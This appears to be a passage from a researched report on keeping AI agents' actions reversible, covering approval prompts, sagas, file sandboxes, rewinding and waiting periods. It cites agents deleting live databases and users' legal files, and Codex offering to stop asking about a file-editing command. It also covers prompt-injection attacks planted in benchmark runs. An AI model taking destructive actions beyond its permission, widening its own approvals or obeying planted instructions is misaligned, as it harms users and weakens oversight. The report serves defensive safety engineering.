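When neither rules nor models can reliably determine whether an action is irreversible, the software can ask a person for approval. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often this would happen, using recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two public benchmarks. The agent was doing harmless work in 1,209 of these runs, and someone had planted malicious instructions in the rest. For each recorded call, the researchers worked out whether a given rule would have required approval. They also checked which rules would have caught the harmful action in 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify that action.

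| Rule for asking | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions stopped, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes, plus tracking of what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with copies saved before private file changes | 1,903 | 29 |

Sorting actions by reversibility therefore led to nine more questions than asking before every write. This is probably because more than 95% of the requests came from simulated airline, retail and telecoms service, where the two rules led to equally many questions. Nearly every change in those jobs is a booking, a refund or a change to an account, and none of these is exactly restorable.

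Saved copies helped with only one request because the harmless runs included only one suitable file change. Most changes in coding are file edits, so copies could plausibly remove a large share of the questions there, but the replay didn't test this.

The better result against attacks came from a different feature. Once an agent has read data, the rule treats any later call that could send data out as R4 unless the user has already approved the destination. All 11 extra catches depend on counting web page fetches as a way to send data out. If the rule treats them as ordinary reading, the result drops back to 18 of 29. The recordings also come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

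Needing somebody there to answer the agent's requests is a bigger burden than the time spent answering them. With about 1.6 requests per run, the user would spend about 24 seconds on each run if each request took 15 seconds to answer. But of the 770 harmless runs that the agent completed successfully, only 119 would have finished without a question. An agent working overnight would have stopped in the other 651 and waited until morning.

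People respond to approval prompts by turning them off. The developers in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* had disabled approvals because the interruptions slowed their work, so the two `DROP TABLE` commands ran without review.

A person who answers a confirmation prompt may have no more information than the software. Grigorev would not have learned from the prompt "Run `terraform destroy`?" that the state file listed his live database.

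Software can also mistake an unrelated reply for consent. *POLAR* includes a variant that asks the customer for consent instead of refusing. Before asking, it searches the customer's last three messages for words such as "yes", "ok" or "sure", and goes ahead without asking if one appears with no "not" or "don't" before it. If a customer has just written "sure" in reply to a question about her seat, the software could treat that as consent to cancel her flight.

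## Can systems be built so that more agent actions can be undone?

Software often can't identify irreversible actions in advance, and asking a person before every action slows the work. Engineers can also change the systems that agents act on so that fewer mistakes are permanent.

### What better planning can't fix

Zhai and colleagues study users who change a request while the agent is working on it. Suppose a user asks an agent to organise an indoor dinner. The agent reads her calendar, writes a seating plan and pays a restaurant a deposit. Then she decides to have a barbecue in the park instead.

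Reading the calendar changed nothing, and the agent can delete the seating plan. If the restaurant keeps part of the deposit as a fee, the agent can compensate for the booking, but the user loses the fee whatever the agent does next. If the deposit was the user's whole budget and the restaurant refuses any refund, no agent can organise the barbecue the user now wants. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only different tools can reduce these losses, such as tools that include a cancellation function or delay the irreversible step, and that a better planner or a stronger model can't.

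The proof "follows directly from the definitions". An irreversible action is one that nobody can repair, so a request that requires repairing it must fail. Deciding which class an action belongs to is harder, and the definitions are loose on this point.

- **Harmless actions.** The formula for an "idempotent" action is exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file fits, because a second deletion changes nothing more. Zhai and colleagues also write that idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, which excludes deletion, but their formula doesn't require it.
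- **Irreversible actions.** This class includes actions whose compensation has a "prohibitive" cost. Losing $400 may be prohibitive for a student and trivial for a company, so "impossible" sometimes means "too expensive for this user".
- **Compensable actions.** A compensation counts if the result is acceptable under the changed request. Nobody can therefore be sure of an action's class until the user has changed her mind.

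They also use the share of an agent's tools that are compensable or irreversible to estimate how many such actions it will take. If 5 of 20 tools fall into these categories, they expect at least 50 such actions in 200 calls. This assumes the agent uses every tool equally often, but coding agents mostly read and edit files.

The limit also applies only after the action has run. Planning matters a great deal before then, because an agent with the same tools avoids losing the deposit if it asks "indoors or outdoors?" before paying.

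Zhai and colleagues' experiment shows that planning helps afterwards too. Their agent goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for what followed, and continues from there. With the model DeepSeek-V3, this method scored 3.07 out of 5, about the same as starting over (3.17), but discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps instead of 11.4. The tools were simulated, and each came labelled with its class. Real tools don't come labelled, and Waghmare and Sufi's review showed how hard they are to label.

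### Cancelling a trip in reverse order

A database transaction that runs for hours can keep other transactions waiting for the records it uses. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into short transactions that commit one at a time. Each has a compensating transaction meant to undo its effects. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

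An agent could book a weekend trip this way.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a hotel room | Cancel for free |
| 2 | Rent a car, delivered to the hotel | Cancel for a $30 fee |
| 3 | Buy a $150 concert ticket | None, because the seller gives no refunds |

If the concert sells out before step 3, the agent cancels the car and then the hotel, and the user loses $30. Cancelling the hotel first could leave a car on its way to a hotel where she has no room. The agent buys the ticket last because that purchase has no compensating action. If the agent had bought it first and then found every hotel full, the user would have lost $150.

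A saga doesn't put everything back, because it can't hide its unfinished work from others the way an ordinary transaction does. While the agent held the room, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and cancelling the booking doesn't bring that guest back.

A cancellation can also fail. If the hotel's server doesn't answer, the program can try again, as long as cancelling twice does no further harm. If the hotel refuses because the deadline for free cancellation has passed, trying again won't help. The program then needs another remedy, such as moving the booking to a different date, or a person who can negotiate. It could also keep the room and the car and find another concert. Whichever it does, it needs a record of which steps and cancellations went through, or the user may arrive to find a car but no room.

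Programmers normally write the compensations before the saga runs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it may choose one that nobody has written a compensation for.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for agents, pairs each action with an undo action. Developers can supply the pairs. Otherwise the language model writes the undo call, and the program records whether it worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once". Even one failure may be unacceptable if the action deleted a customer list. For files and databases, the program can first test both actions on a copy or a small made-up database.

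Patil and colleagues' example of an undo is deleting a Slack message, which doesn't help if the recipient has read it. For actions with no undo, such as sending an email, they propose "damage confinement", which means limiting what the agent can do. A user might let an agent read her email but not send any.

### Making changes to files reversible

Several research systems go further than the checkpoints in commercial coding agents. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that sorts shell commands by a set of rules. It runs harmless commands directly and blocks known destructive ones. Before any other command, such as a package installation, it copies the whole project folder. It restores the copy if the command fails and deletes the copy if the command succeeds.

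Yan reports that this adds 14.5% to the running time. But the test installation took 39% longer with the sandbox (6.51 seconds) than without it (4.69 seconds). The project was only 250 MB, and copying a larger one would take longer.

The rule for when to restore the copy is a bigger weakness. A command that deletes the wrong folder normally reports success, so the program leaves the folder deleted and discards the copy. The sandbox also can't undo web requests. Yan suggests using sagas for those. For example, if an agent rents a cloud server and a later check fails, the program also tells the provider to shut the server down.

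*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 42% of the cases where an agent did harm or someone demonstrated an attack, the effects reached beyond the project folder, which is all that most checkpoints cover. Where the outcome was known, 40% of users couldn't recover everything. In one case, an agent copied iCloud placeholder files over 110 legal documents from a divorce and then deleted them.

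Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the disk.

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS writes every change to a holding area, and the agent sees the files as if the changes were real.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists for the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. It can also go forward again if that was a mistake.
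4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies or discards them. The agent can't apply its own changes.

This avoids Yan's problem, because a destructive command that succeeds is still reversible. Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 commands that look ordinary but do hidden damage, such as a code checker that deletes source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and stopped to ask in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight cases. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, and the changes stayed in the holding area for the user to reject. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so damage stood out more than it would in a real build, which can change thousands of files.

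In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to apply changes to more than 100,000 files. It doesn't cover databases or outside services. If an agent uploads a file from the holding area, discarding the file doesn't undo the upload. YoloFS also can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so it asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places.

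### Letting the agent rewind itself

An agent may also get stuck without having destroyed anything, because it took a wrong approach an hour earlier. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide to go back. The system saves the conversation and the project's files together before the model chooses each step. When the agent rewinds, the system restores both to the same moment and adds the agent's note about what went wrong.

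They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, and then removed one part at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewinding, complete system | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than never rewinding. The model continued from a point in the conversation that no longer matched the files on disk. Many products let users create the same mismatch by rewinding only the conversation.

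One task shows the difference between restoring and compensating. An agent had to repair a library for astronomy files and leave six deliberately broken test files untouched. It ran a tool with the wrong setting, which repaired the broken files too. An agent that couldn't rewind made new broken files later. The library rejected them, as it should, but their contents differed from the originals and the task failed. The agent that could rewind restored the originals and finished the task.

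The gains may be smaller in ordinary use. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82 tasks themselves, and after each attempt a checker showed the agent which requirement it had failed. Few users have such a checker, and an agent that doesn't detect its failure has no reason to rewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, rewinding raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%.

AgentRewind can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to running programs, so the note an agent keeps after a rewind matters for safety as well as success. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates what stays true after a rewind from what doesn't, and its method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. For example, "The installer needs version 3" stays true after a rewind, but "I have installed the library" does not. "I have emailed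 the supplier" also stays true, so leaving it out of the note could lead the agent to send a second email.

### Undoing repairs to a live system

Experimenting is hardest on a service that customers are using. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair failures in cloud systems, including one used only to undo changes.

Before each repair, the system records its current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system checks whether a severity score, which counts alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines, has gone up. If it has, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. The system refuses any action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

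Undo is practical here because platforms such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, work from a written description of how the system should look. If the undo agent restores the old description, the platform changes the system to match.

The agents, using the 2024 model GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 simulated repair problems when they could undo failed repairs and try again, three when they could try again but not undo, and two when they had only one attempt. Failed repairs evidently left the system harder to fix. Thirteen problems is a very small sample, though. On a second set of 18, the agents solved several by restarting components until the simulated fault disappeared, which Chen and colleagues concede may not work in reality. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of such research, notes that evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from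 code repositories and test systems.

Chen and colleagues prove that their agents never leave the system in a worse state than they found it. The proof assumes that every undo is exact, and it covers the system's state only between repair attempts, not during them. In one of their examples, the severity score rises from 15 to 30 during a failed repair and then returns to 15, but customer orders that failed in the meantime are still lost. The design also lets only one agent change the system at a time. They acknowledge that an application's own data and its dealings with outside parties may need separate compensating actions.

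### Adding a waiting period

An email or payment service can create an undo window by delaying the final effect of a request.

| Design | During the waiting period | What happens if nobody looks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The message stays with the sender | Nobody sends it | Someone has to read the drafts |
| Delayed sending | The message waits in a queue | It goes out | Slower delivery |
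| Soft deletion | The data is hidden but still exists | The service removes it | Storage, and a copy of data that perhaps should be gone |
| Payment hold | The bank sets the money aside | Depends on whether the shop claims it | The customer can't use the money |
| Two-step commitment | A hotel keeps a room free until the customer confirms | The hotel releases the room | Nobody else can book it |

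The third column matters most for agents, which often work unsupervised. If an agent makes a wrong booking at 2 a.m., it does less harm if the booking lapses unless someone confirms it than if the booking becomes final by morning.

The waiting period also has to be longer than the time people take to notice a mistake. Gmail's 30 seconds are enough for a person who spots a typo just after pressing "send", but not for someone who checks an agent's work the next morning. The agent must not be able to end the period early, as an agent on Azure can if it has permission to purge encryption keys.

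After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a 48-hour waiting period of this kind, though it covers whole disks and not tables deleted inside a database. After its own incident, Replit limited the damage an agent can do by separating development databases from live ones.

### When nothing can be undone

Some actions will stay irreversible, so the remaining options are to prevent the wrong ones or keep them small.

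A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Chen and colleagues tell their agents to use one whenever Kubernetes allows it, and Patil and colleagues want more services to offer previews that a user can approve. A preview that lists a live database by name is far more useful than the bare command `terraform destroy`, but the system may change between the preview and the real run. An email preview shows the text and the address but not whether the recipient should have the information.

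Narrow permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. If the access token that PocketOS's agent found had worked only for web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion.

Spending limits do the same for money, but a limit on each purchase isn't enough. One ChatGPT customer reported 296 charges. With a limit of $50 per purchase, an agent that made that many purchases could still spend $14,800. A limit on total spending caps the loss, but the agent could still spend the whole amount on the wrong things.

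Human approval is the most common safeguard, and the usual objection is that people who get too many requests stop reading them. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports. In 31 reports, the user was asked for approval, but the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

These figures only partly support the objection. In most of the 80 cases, people had switched the requests off rather than approved them unread. The collection also leaves out cases in which a request prevented harm, because nobody files a complaint about those. Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically also fits the objection, but those users interrupt more often too, so some may have found a way of supervising that suits them better.

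There is more direct evidence that approval requests are hard to read. When Zhong and colleagues asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command that made the change. Accepting would have let Codex use that command on any other file without asking.

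YoloFS asks users for permission by file instead of by command. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers to permission requests per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Codex also needed 0.4, because it runs commands in a restricted area and asks only when a command has to leave that area. A program answered the requests and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so more cautious users would see more requests.

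YoloFS also replaces many small approvals with one review at the end, which could bring the same problem back. In one test, a deployment script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion and accepted it as normal. The user's list would also have shown the deletion, but the tests included no users, so nobody knows how many would have caught it.
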